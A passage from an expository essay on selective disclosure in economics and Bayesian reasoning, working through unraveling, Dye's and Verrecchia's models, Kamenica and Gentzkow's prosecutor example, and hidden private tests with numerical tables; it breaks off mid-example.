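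The next table compares his rule with three others. As before, information is the expected fall in entropy, and the buyer gains 1 by accepting a sound device and loses 1 by accepting a faulty one.

| What the audience sees | Posteriors, with their probabilities | Information (bits) | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 0.8 (0.4), 0.4 (0.4), 0.1 (0.2) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| One pass if there is any | 0.6 (0.8), 0.1 (0.2) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
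| The first result, whatever it is | 0.67 (0.6), 0.25 (0.4) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The first pass, with its test named | 0.67 (0.6), 0.4 (0.2), 0.1 (0.2) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Under the discloser's rule, the audience loses 0.10 of the 0.23 bits that the two results contain, because it can't distinguish a device that passed twice from one that passed once. All the information comes from the results, and the selection removes some of it, which is the reverse of Premise 4.

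The selected report still carries slightly more information than a single test whose result the discloser always publishes. Silence under his rule means the device failed twice, which is much stronger evidence than one fail. But the selected report is less useful to the buyer, who will accept every device with a reported pass, including 32 faulty ones.

In the last row of the table, the discloser reports the first test if the device passed it, and reports the second only if the device failed the first but passed the second. Someone who reads that the device passed the second test can infer that it failed the first. This true report should therefore lower her credence that the device is sound from 0.5 to 0.4, even though sound devices pass the second test more often than unsound ones.

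### A meaningless score

Some cases also fit the original argument literally. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the device's "score" is high or low. The discloser knows the device's condition from another source. He ignores the score and publishes it with probability 0.9 if the device is sound and 0.3 if it is faulty.

Given any published score, high or low, the device is three times as likely to be sound as faulty, so the audience's credence that it is sound should rise to 0.75. Silence should lower it to 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The discloser publishes 60% of the time, so the expected posterior is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. The score adds nothing beyond the fact of its publication, which carries about 0.30 bits, more than both results of the real test, and is worth 0.30 to the buyer.

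So premise 4 is true here. Premise 2 is also true, even in the strong sense that the score changes nobody's belief, but it is true because a coin determined the score, not because of premise 1. The decision to publish is informative because the discloser must have learned the device's condition by inspecting it himself, and the audience can indirectly see what he found from his decision.

If he published the buyer's real test according to the same probabilities, both ratios would matter. A published pass would raise the odds to 2 × 3, or 6:1, a credence of 0.86. A published fail would multiply the odds by 1/3 for the fail and by 3 for his decision to publish, leaving her credence at exactly 0.5.

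In medical records, both the existence of a laboratory result and its value are informative, unlike the coin-toss score, whose value is not. This is so even though nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of the standard anaesthetists' scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the first, which is the healthiest. The existence of a result is therefore a sign of illness, even before anyone reads the value, and researchers who study only patients with plenty of data will get an unusually sick sample. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* gives one reason for such patterns: doctors often order tests because they already suspect something. That suspicion plays the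 same part as the discloser's private knowledge.

### When the audience does not know the rule

An audience rarely knows exactly how a discloser chooses which results to report. A Bayesian can give each possible disclosure rule a probability and update beliefs about the device and the rule together. Suppose the buyer thinks the discloser is equally likely to be open or selective, whatever the device's condition. An open discloser runs one test and publishes the result. A selective discloser runs two tests and reports a single pass if at least one test passes.

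If he reports a pass, her credence that the device is sound should be 0.63, between the 0.67 she should hold if she knew he was open and the 0.60 if she knew he was selective. Her credence that he is selective should also rise from 0.5 to 0.57, because a selective discloser reports a pass 80% of the time and an open one 60%. A published fail would prove that he is open and lower her credence in the device to 0.25. Silence would prove that he is selective and lower it to 0.1. Weighted by the probabilities of a pass (0.7), a fail (0.2) and silence (0.1), her three possible credences in the device still average 0.5.

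This protects her only if she gives the actual disclosure rule nonzero probability. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) shows that a reader who averages the displayed results can be a perfect Bayesian with a wrong model, which assumes that the choice of what to display is independent of both the truth and the results. A reader with the right model would use the probabilities that each discloser publishes or withholds.

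She also cannot always discover her mistake by reading more reports. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set of message frequencies is compatible with harmless selection under some probability distribution. Grünwald and Halpern add that this distribution may have to exclude situations the reader considers possible. For instance, Monty Hall might sometimes open door 2 and sometimes door 3, always revealing an empty room. A contestant who always picks door 1 could then treat his choices as harmless only by assuming that the money is always behind door 1 or never behind it. A reader who knows something about the facts independently of the reports can therefore sometimes rule out harmless selection.

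For people who don't want to assign probabilities to disclosure rules, *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) proposes preparing for the worst case. In its example, a speaker sees the roll of a fair die and must truthfully say either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. After a 1 or a 2 he must name the first set, but after a 3 or a 4 he can name either. If he makes that choice at random, then when he names the first set, the right probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, although most people would give each of the four numbers 1/4.

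Van Ommen and colleagues recommend these same probabilities to a listener who doesn't know how the speaker chooses. They treat the speaker as an opponent trying to make her predictions as bad as possible, and measure her loss as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. If she gives the obvious answer and assigns 1/4 to each number in the set, her loss is always 2 bits. If she uses the recommended probabilities, her expected loss is about 1.92 bits whatever rule the speaker follows.

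Speakers rarely want to be as uninformative as possible. A company, for example, is more likely to want to make its performance look as good as possible. The method's recommended probabilities can also depend on how we measure losses, even in simple games. The method is therefore most useful when the listener knows very little about the speaker. If she knows what he wants, she can use that to work out which rules he is likely to follow.

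### Rules that are too hard to reason about

Even a listener willing to assign every rule a probability may be unable to do the calculation. She needs a probability for each thing the speaker might have said in each situation, and she often cannot list these possible statements in advance. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this with van Fraassen's story of Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in an area divided into Red and Blue territory. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in one particular half of it. Before the call, she had almost certainly not considered how probable such a message was, and she could not have known she would need to.

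Demski (2020) goes further in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, arguing that the calculation can be impossible for any computer, even if the listener's hypotheses include a perfect model of the speaker. He assumes that the listener believes whatever the speaker says, gives a nonzero probability to every list of statements that a program could produce, and never gives a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to more than 1.

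Suppose the speaker recites, one by one, every claim provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic. As he continues, the listener becomes more confident that he is doing this, and eventually her credence exceeds 1/2. Since she believes whatever he says, she must then give a probability above 1/2 to every provable claim, including those he has not reached yet, and below 1/2 to every claim the axioms refute. Her credences would separate the provable claims from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. In the worst case, she would need to know everything the speaker will ever say to update correctly on one statement.

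This result applies to a listener who considers every speaker a program could imitate. A buyer who considers only two or three disclosure rules can do the sums by hand, as in the examples above, but she may have left out the rule the discloser is following.

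## Voluntary disclosure and the inference from silence

In the example of two tests and one reported pass, the discloser reports a single pass whenever the device passes at least once. But he has little reason to follow this rule when the device passes both tests, because he could raise the buyer's credence that it is sound from 0.6 to 0.8 by publishing both results. If he publishes both passes whenever he can, a report of one pass implies that the device failed the other test, so the buyer's credence after that report should be only 0.4.

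Economists study such choices as disclosure games. The discloser holds some results and wants the audience to think as well of the device as possible. He cannot lie, because the audience can check whatever he publishes, but he can withhold results. An equilibrium consists of a disclosure rule and the audience's interpretation of each possible report, including silence. The discloser cannot gain by departing from the rule given those interpretations, and the audience forms them using Bayes' rule, assuming he follows the disclosure rule. The audience can therefore work out the disclosure rule from what the discloser wants, without being told it.

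### Unraveling

Suppose the buyer knows that the device took two tests, and that the discloser must publish both results or neither. There are three grades of record:

| Record | Probability | Buyer's credence if he publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| One pass and one fail | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two fails | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If he stayed silent whatever the record, the buyer would learn nothing from his silence and her credence would remain 0.5. With two passes, he can raise it by publishing, so he will. Silence then implies one of the two lower grades, and her credence after it drops to (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.3. Publishing one pass and one fail would give him 0.4, which is higher, so he will publish that record too. Silence now implies two fails and lowers her credence to 0.1, just as publishing them would. She learns as much as she would if the law required him to publish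 everything.

This process is called unraveling. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 revealed their grades, a silent student would have an expected average of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would want to reveal theirs too. The expected average of a silent student would then drop to 2.45, and so on down to 2.0.

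The argument also applies to vague statements. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who says that a box contains at least six apples. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it contained seven he would have said "at least seven". They can infer this without previous experience with the seller, as long as they understand what he wants and what he could have said.

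Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman and a buyer, using the law of iterated expectations, which also gives premise 1. The salesman can always publish everything he knows, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. But both estimates average to her prior estimate, so they must be equal, and the salesman can never do better than full disclosure.

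Milgrom has to rule out one odd equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore makes only uninformative ones. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including those the salesman never makes in equilibrium.

Unraveling depends on several assumptions. The audience must know that the discloser has the results and know what he wants it to believe. Publishing must be free, and the audience must be able to verify what he publishes. The audience must also be suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence, and when its opinion of the device improves slightly, it must do something the discloser likes slightly better.

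### Disclosers who may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price but not affect its future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information, and if so he cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the audience's problem as two layers of uncertainty, one about the facts and one about what the speaker knows.

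To see how this stops the unraveling, suppose that a device's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that the buyer wants to estimate it. The discloser has a 1/2 chance of holding a result that shows the quality exactly. He publishes a result only if it is above some threshold T.

Silence can then arise in two ways. With probability 1/2 he has no result, and the average quality is 1/2. With probability T/2 he has a result below T, and the average quality is T/2. The buyer's estimate after silence is therefore

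(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

A discloser whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so this estimate must equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

The discloser withholds only results below 0.414. If he withheld everything below the average of 0.5, the buyer's estimate after silence would be about 0.417, and he would do better to publish a result of 0.45. The unraveling starts as before, but it stops at 0.414 because silence may still come from a discloser with nothing to publish.

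The buyer's average estimate stays at 0.5. The discloser publishes with probability 0.293, and the published results average 0.707. He stays silent with probability 0.707, which leaves her estimate at 0.414. The average is therefore 0.293 × 0.707 + 0.707 × 0.414 = 0.5. A discloser with a bad result gains from silence at the expense of one with no result, whose device has an expected quality of 0.5 but is estimated at 0.414.

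The same calculation for other probabilities of holding a result gives:

| Probability that he holds a result | Threshold, and estimate after silence | Probability of silence | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The average estimate is 0.5 in every row. Even a 1% chance that he has no result allows him to withhold the worst 9% of results.

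A discloser known for good devices may be no more willing to publish than one known for bad devices. Smith shows that if quality is normally distributed, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the mean or variance of that distribution. A higher mean raises the disclosure threshold and the results by the same amount.

Sometimes an audience can later tell that a discloser was withholding. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes managers who publish only after investors have learned bad news from another source, to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear. In the example above, a discloser with a result of 0.35 stays silent while the audience's estimate after silence is 0.414. If outside news lowers that estimate to 0.3, he will publish.

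### Disclosure costs

Publishing may also cost something, as in Verrecchia's 1983 model. Suppose the buyer knows that the discloser holds a result, but publishing it costs him 0.1, measured on the same scale as her estimate. He will publish only if the result is at least 0.1 above her estimate after silence. If he withholds every result below T, that estimate is T/2, so T − 0.1 = T/2 and T = 0.2.

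The buyer's estimate is 0.1 after silence, which has a probability of 0.2, and averages 0.6 after publication, which has a probability of 0.8. The overall average is again 0.5, so the discloser pays an average of 0.08 without raising the buyer's average estimate. As Smith points out, the discloser would prefer to commit to never publishing. Without such a commitment, she will want to publish whenever she sees a good result. If publishing cost 0.5 or more, she would publish nothing.

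In Dye's model, everyone who withholds a result gets a higher estimate than he would by publishing. When publishing is costly, withholding can lead to a lower estimate. For example, someone with a result of 0.15 withholds it and gets an estimate of only 0.1, because publishing would cost more than he would gain from the higher estimate.

The cost of disclosure may come from competition instead of an auditor's fee. Good news about demand for a product may attract new firms to the market, which gives the seller a reason to hide it. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm may publish only moderate news and withhold both the best and the worst, so silence could mean that the news is very good.

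Managers also issue bad forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith reports. One likely reason is that the models assume managers care only about the current share price, whereas real managers may publish bad news to avoid lawsuits or build a reputation for openness.

### An unknown amount of evidence

Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer does not know how many pieces of data the salesman has, but does not pursue it. Shin modeled that case in 2003, with each piece of evidence either good or bad. The discloser reports all the good pieces and conceals the bad ones. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, calls this a "sanitization" strategy.

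Suppose the buyer's device took either one test or two, with equal probability, and the seller reports every pass and no fails. (Chance determines the number of tests here; a seller who can decide to run another test raises further problems.) If he reports one pass, the buyer's credence that the device is sound should be 2/3 if there was only one test, and 0.4 if there was a second test that the device failed. Since she doesn't know which happened, she should weigh the two possibilities, which gives 0.56. Her credence should be 0.8 after two reported passes and 0.2 after silence. The probabilities of one reported pass, two reported passes and silence are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so her expected credence is still 0.5.

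A discloser whose only result is a pass cannot prove that there was no second test. Admitting a single fail doesn't help a discloser either, since a suspicious buyer may assume there was another.

When there is no upper limit on the amount of evidence, no report can fully remove this suspicion. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) discusses hedge funds that trade privately before they accept outside investors. The manager can later publish a record that begins on any date he likes, and investors don't know when trading began. However long the record is, he may have left out earlier losses.

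Even so, a manager may publish some low returns that he could have cut. If every manager with a poor record published nothing, investors would think very badly of an empty record. A manager whose record was only slightly poor would then do better to publish all of it. Jiang contrasts this with Dziuda's 2011 model, in which some disclosers are honest and publish everything, so a strategic discloser may admit some unfavourable evidence to look honest.

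### Audiences that expect more evidence

In the example above, a buyer who thinks a second test more likely should be more suspicious of a report of one pass. The next table shows her credence that the device is sound if she gives a second test a probability of 0.5, as before, or 0.8:

| Passes reported | Second test has probability 0.5 | Second test has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 |
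| One | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If she gives it a probability of 0.8, a truthful report of one pass lowers her credence below the 0.5 she started with. Two reported passes still raise her credence to 0.8, because there is no third test for him to hide.

A discloser with a pass and a fail can imitate one who has only a pass by hiding the fail, but the reverse is impossible. Rappoport defines one audience as expecting more evidence than another if, for every pair of disclosers in which one can imitate the other by hiding evidence, it gives relatively more probability to the one who can. Rappoport proves that an audience that expects more evidence responds no more favourably to any discloser than the other audience does, whatever decision it has to make. Conversely, if one audience responds less favourably than another for every possible decision, and both consider the same bodies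 of evidence possible, it must expect more evidence.

This is easy to see in Dye's model, where raising the probability that the discloser holds a result lowers the audience's estimate after silence. The theorem extends the conclusion to cases with many kinds of evidence, such as a prosecutor who may have DNA, witnesses, both or neither. It also implies that a discloser benefits when the audience thinks he is more likely to be honest, because it is then less suspicious that a modest report conceals something.

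The theorem covers only the equilibrium that is best for the audience. Rappoport gives an example of another equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent and the audience's estimate rises when it expects more evidence.

Rappoport uses the theorem to explain the "CSI effect", citing a 2009 study in which Shelton, Kim and Barak found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. The finding is consistent with the theorem, but such jurors may also be better at recognising weak forensic evidence.

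A discloser would like the audience to think he has less evidence than he does. Suppose that in Dye's model he holds a result with probability 0.9, but the buyer thinks the probability is 0.5. Her estimate after silence will be 0.414, and he will withhold any result below that. Her estimate will then average about 0.57, although the true average quality is 0.5. If instead he holds a result with probability 0.5 and she thinks it is 0.9, her estimate will average about 0.38. In both cases her average estimate differs from the true average because she is wrong about how often silence conceals a result.

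### Unverifiable claims and unknown motives

Some claims are too costly to verify. As Grossman observes, a seller can prove what a diamond weighs, but a doctor cannot easily prove that he is the best in the world at treating ulcers. A seller who can't prove quality can offer a warranty instead, if both sides can observe whether the product later breaks down.

In Grossman's model, buyers dislike risk and the probability of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. A full warranty leaves a buyer equally well off whether or not the product breaks down, so she doesn't need to know how likely a breakdown is. If a seller offers less, she infers that his product is too poor for the offer to be worth taking. All sellers therefore offer a full warranty at the same price, whatever the quality of their products. She learns nothing about quality from the warranty, but the seller can't profit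 from her ignorance.

Unraveling can also fail if the audience doesn't know what the discloser wants. Suppose the discloser certainly has a result, but the buyer can't tell whether he is the device's maker or a rival who wants her to think badly of it, and the two are equally likely. The maker withholds results below the estimate she would form after silence, and the rival withholds results above it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this estimate is 1/2, and half of all results stay hidden. The maker's bad results and the rival's good ones balance, so silence leaves her estimate unchanged.

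### Buyers with few options

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can purchase any quantity, so any improvement in her opinion of the product increases how much she buys. Many buyers, however, can only accept or reject. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that a seller facing such a buyer may be able to withhold information even though publishing it is free and the buyer knows he has it.

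Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the buyer will accept a device only if its expected quality is at least 3/4. If the seller published every result exactly, he would make a sale with probability 1/4. Suppose he instead says only that the quality is "at least 1/2" whenever that is true. The devices he describes this way have an average quality of 3/4, so the buyer accepts them, and he makes a sale with probability 1/2. A seller whose device has a quality of 0.95 gains nothing by proving it, because the buyer accepts the device anyway. The unraveling therefore never starts, since sellers of the best devices have no reason to disclose more.

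With more options, the qualities that share a message can fall in separate ranges. Suppose the seller also has a basic version, which earns him half as much and which the buyer will take if expected quality is at least 1/2. In the seller's best equilibrium, he sends the message that sells the full version when quality is above about 0.69 or between 0.25 and 0.31. He includes just enough low qualities to bring the average down to 3/4.

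These games also have an equilibrium in which the seller discloses everything, and others between the two extremes. Shishkin and colleagues suggest that this variety may help explain why disclosure policies differ so much in practice. The variety also makes the theory less useful for predicting what a particular seller will do.

### Average belief and premise 4

If an audience understands how a discloser decides what to publish, its estimate after disclosure will, on average, equal its estimate before, as in the earlier examples of selected reports. The discloser's choice of what to publish changes how the devices are grouped, but not their overall average.

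Selective disclosure can change how much the audience learns. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the buyer's device took its usual single test, and the discloser publishes a pass but hides a fail. A published pass raises her credence that the device is sound to 2/3, and silence lowers it to 3/7, or about 0.43. She would expect to gain about 0.062 bits if he published every result, but she expects to gain only about 0.035 bits when he hides fails, because silence could then mean either a failed test or no test.

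When disclosure unravels completely, the choice of which results to disclose tells the audience nothing beyond the results themselves, because the audience infers the worst result from silence. In Dye's model, silence is informative only because it may conceal a bad result. So strategic withholding does not make premise 4 true.

The fixed average gives the audience only limited protection. The seller who says "at least 1/2" sells twice as many devices as he would under full disclosure, while the buyer's average estimate stays at 0.5. Half of the devices she accepts are below the quality she requires.

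An audience that does not understand the game lacks even this protection. Suppose a discloser certainly holds a result, but the buyer treats his silence as no news and keeps her estimate at 0.5. He will publish only results above 0.5, which average 0.75, and her estimate will average 0.625. Experiments can test whether real audiences make this mistake.

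## Chosen tests and hidden further tests

In the disclosure games above, the discloser chooses which results to publish but not which tests to run. The maker of a device usually chooses both. If he designs a test and commits to publishing the result, he withholds nothing, but he can still design the test to sell more devices, even to a buyer who knows exactly what he is doing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

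Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially give guilt a probability of 0.3, and the judge will convict if she ends up giving it at least 0.5. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

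Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always establishes the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation is less accurate than that. It incriminates every guilty defendant, but also three innocent ones in seven. Among a hundred defendants, the outcomes are:

| | Incriminated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
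| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge's credence after an incriminating outcome is 0.5, which is just enough. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. A prosecutor who did not want to rely on this could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people, at almost no cost to his conviction rate.)

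Her average credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as the martingale property requires. It would also be 0.3 with no investigation or a perfect one, but the conviction rate would be 0% or 30%, respectively. The martingale property fixes the average belief but not the average action, because the judge's decision jumps at 0.5 instead of changing in proportion to her credence. A perfect investigation gives her a credence of 1 in the guilt of 30 out of 100 defendants, which is more than the prosecutor needs. His best investigation gives her a credence of 0.5 for 60 defendants, which adds up to the same total. If she instead imposed a fine proportional to her credence, the average fine would be the same whichever investigation he chose.

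The investigation is informative because it lowers the judge's expected entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.60, but it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She is right about 70 of every 100 defendants, as she would be if she acquitted them all. The prosecutor gets his extra convictions by choosing what to find out. He publishes everything he finds, so none of the information comes from a choice of what to disclose, as premise 4 would require.

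The conviction rate is also a poor guide to how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best investigation, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, or 20% of all defendants. But the share could be close to 70% if every convicted defendant and almost half of the acquitted ones were guilty.

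### Finding the best test on a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's credence in guilt, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The graph stays at 0 until the credence reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there.

An investigation with two possible outcomes gives two points on this graph, one for each credence it may produce. Since the two credences must average 0.3, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at credence 0.3, of the straight line joining the points. For the perfect investigation, the line runs from a payoff of 0 at credence 0 to a payoff of 1 at credence 1, so its height at 0.3 is 0.3. For the best investigation, the line starts at the same point but reaches a payoff of 1 at credence 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6, which is the highest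 that any pair of points can give.

Doing this for every prior gives the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original graph. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the credence goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The prosecutor gains from an investigation wherever the closure is above the graph, which is at every prior between 0 and 0.5. If a payoff graph is itself concave, the discloser can do no better than reveal nothing, and if it is convex, he can do no better than reveal everything.

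This method works because the martingale property is the only constraint on the judge's possible credences. If a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some test produces it. To find how often the test must give a particular result in a given state, we multiply the state's posterior after that result by the result's overall probability, then divide by the state's prior. For example, an innocent defendant must get an incriminating result with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

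The maker of the device can use the same method. Suppose a clinic has a prior credence of 0.5 that the device is sound and will accept it only if that credence reaches 0.8. The buyer's usual test can raise it only to 2/3, so the maker would sell nothing. A perfect inspection would lead to a sale with probability 0.5. The maker's best test passes every sound device and a quarter of the faulty ones. A pass has a probability of 0.625 and raises the clinic's credence to exactly 0.8.

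If the clinic knows which test the maker ran and can verify the result, he doesn't need to promise to publish it, because unraveling produces the same outcomes as a promise would. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication could give the discloser a higher expected payoff, so economists use this payoff as a benchmark and call it the commitment payoff.

According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, a maker who has seen the result of the best test never wants to run another. This is right if he has to publish the second result whatever it is, because the two tests together then amount to a single test, and he has already chosen the best one. But he may want to run another if he can hide its result.

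### Further tests in private

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a discloser who commits to a first test and publishes its result. He can then run more tests in private, up to a maximum number that only he knows, and publish whichever results he likes. The audience can verify what he publishes but cannot see the rest. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run unregistered ones after a drug's approval.

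In their main example, the audience has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the discloser. For the device, these could be no order, a small order and a large order. The buyer places no order if her credence that the device is sound is below 1/3, a large order if it is above 2/3, and a small order in between. We can assume that she chooses the larger order at each cut-off.

The payoff graph now has three steps. The string over it rises from 0 at credence 0 to 2 at credence 1/3, then less steeply to 3 at credence 2/3, and then stays flat. If the buyer's prior is 1/2, the string's height there is 2.5. The maker's best test therefore leaves her credence at either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Two-thirds of sound devices and one-third of faulty ones pass this test. The maker's payoff would be 2 with no test and would average 1.5 with a perfect inspection.

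If the device fails, the buyer's credence is 1/3 and she places a small order. But before she orders, the maker could have an engineer inspect the device secretly. If it is sound, he publishes the report and gets a large order. If it is faulty, he keeps quiet and still gets the small order, provided the buyer suspects nothing. If the device passes, he has no reason to do this, since he already gets the large order.

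Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if it leaves possible a state that the discloser would rather reveal. In the example, the non-credible beliefs are the credences strictly between 0 and 2/3. A credence of 0 rules out good news, and from 2/3 upwards good news would not increase the order.

A buyer who understands this will be more suspicious of silence after a fail. Suppose she thinks each maker has a 1/2 chance of being able to arrange an inspection and will publish the report only if it is good. Of 60 devices that fail the public test, 20 are sound and 40 are faulty. The makers of 10 sound devices will publish good reports, which leaves 10 sound devices among the 50 whose makers are silent. Her credence that a silent maker's device is sound is therefore 1/5, and she orders nothing. A maker who has no further test and is hiding nothing loses the order too. The example shows why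 she can't rely on the public result alone, though it is not yet an equilibrium, because a maker who can run another test would adapt to her suspicion.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

The maker can remove the buyer's suspicion if she knows how many further tests he can run. If he can run exactly one, he tosses a coin, treats the toss as his test and publishes the outcome. The toss is irrelevant to the device's condition, but it uses up the only test he could have hidden. The buyer's credence stays at 1/3, and the maker gets his small order. With a known capacity of five tests, he would publish five coin tosses. Dai and colleagues prove that a discloser whose capacity is known gets his commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

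This stops working when the buyer doesn't know how many tests the maker can run. However many coin tosses the maker publishes, the buyer may suspect one more test. The uncertainty causes this problem, since a maker known to have a hundred spare tests could publish a hundred coin tosses.

Their first theorem applies when the discloser prefers higher actions and the audience has more reason to take them in better states, as in the example. If every belief that the best public test can produce is credible, there is an equilibrium in which the discloser gets his commitment payoff, whatever the audience thinks about his capacity. If at least one is not credible, then under some views about his capacity, every equilibrium leaves him worse off by at least some fixed amount. These include views close to an even spread over a large enough range of numbers.

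To prove the second part, Dai and colleagues compare disclosers of different capacities. A maker with one more test than another can copy the other maker and then use the spare test for a secret inspection whenever the buyer's belief is non-credible. In the example, if the copied maker leaves the buyer with the beliefs of the best public test, there is a 1/6 probability that the device is sound and the buyer's credence is 1/3. In that case, a good report raises the maker's payoff from 2 to 3, so each spare test adds at least 1/6 on average. If makers of every capacity produced those beliefs, nineteen spare tests would add more than 3, but payoffs can't differ by more than 3. With enough possible capacities, the makers can't all come close to the commitment payoff.

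The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because more evidence of guilt would gain him nothing. His best investigation leaves the judge's probability of guilt at 0 or 0.5, and she already convicts at 0.5. In some equilibrium, he can therefore get his 60% conviction rate however many secret investigations she thinks he can run. The maker whose clinic demands 0.8 is in the same position.

The second theorem has a stronger condition, but it covers any sufficiently spread-out view of the discloser's capacity. In at least one state, the discloser must prefer revealing the state to leaving the audience with any belief the best test can produce there. In the example, this condition holds if the prior is below 1/3, because the best test leaves the buyer with a belief of 0 or 1/3, and always 1/3 if the device is sound. The condition fails at a prior of 1/2, because some sound devices leave her with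 a belief of 2/3.

When the discloser's testing capacity can take only a few values, uncertainty about it may leave him no worse off. In another of their examples, the audience has four actions, worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 to the discloser, and it moves from each to the next when its belief reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8, and the discloser's best public test would leave the audience at 1/4 or 1/2 with equal probability. Suppose instead that his public test is uninformative and that he can run one private test with probability 2/3. If he can, he runs a test that every good case and three-fifths of the bad ones pass, and he publishes only a pass. A published pass moves the audience to 1/2. Silence, which means either a fail or no test, moves it to 1/4. Each happens half the time, so the effect is the same as that of the best public test.

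Under a third theorem, if the audience is nearly certain of the discloser's capacity, there is an equilibrium in which he gets nearly his commitment payoff. But if the audience gives even tiny probabilities to infinitely many capacities, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals everything in his first test. If he ran any other test, the audience would assume the worst state compatible with the published results, since he might always have hidden another test. The maker gets almost 2.5 in the first equilibrium and 1.5 in the second, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur.

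*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion for disclosers, also when the number of tests is unknown. The discloser designs the test so that the best of several results has the right frequency. Suppose the maker selling to the clinic will run his test once or twice, with equal probability, and publish a pass if he gets one. A test that every sound device and 25% of faulty ones pass would now pass too many faulty devices. If he lowers the 25% to about 17.7%, a faulty device will produce at least one pass 25% of the time on average, and a published pass will again raise the clinic's credence to 0.8.

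The two papers differ mainly in how the audience may react to evidence it did not expect. Dai and colleagues require the audience to believe conclusive proof whenever the discloser presents it. The weaker definition of equilibrium in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* allows the audience to disbelieve unexpected proof, so the discloser is no longer tempted to look for it. The stricter requirement seems more realistic when the audience can check published results, as it can in these games.

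### When all testing is private

In other models the audience doesn't even see the first test being run. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a professor who wants a raise from his dean. If the professor reveals a result, he must also reveal every earlier one, but he can hide later ones. The prior probability that his research is good is 1/5. The dean gives a small raise, worth 1 to him, if her credence that it is good is above 2/5, and a big raise, worth 1.2, if her credence is at least 4/5.

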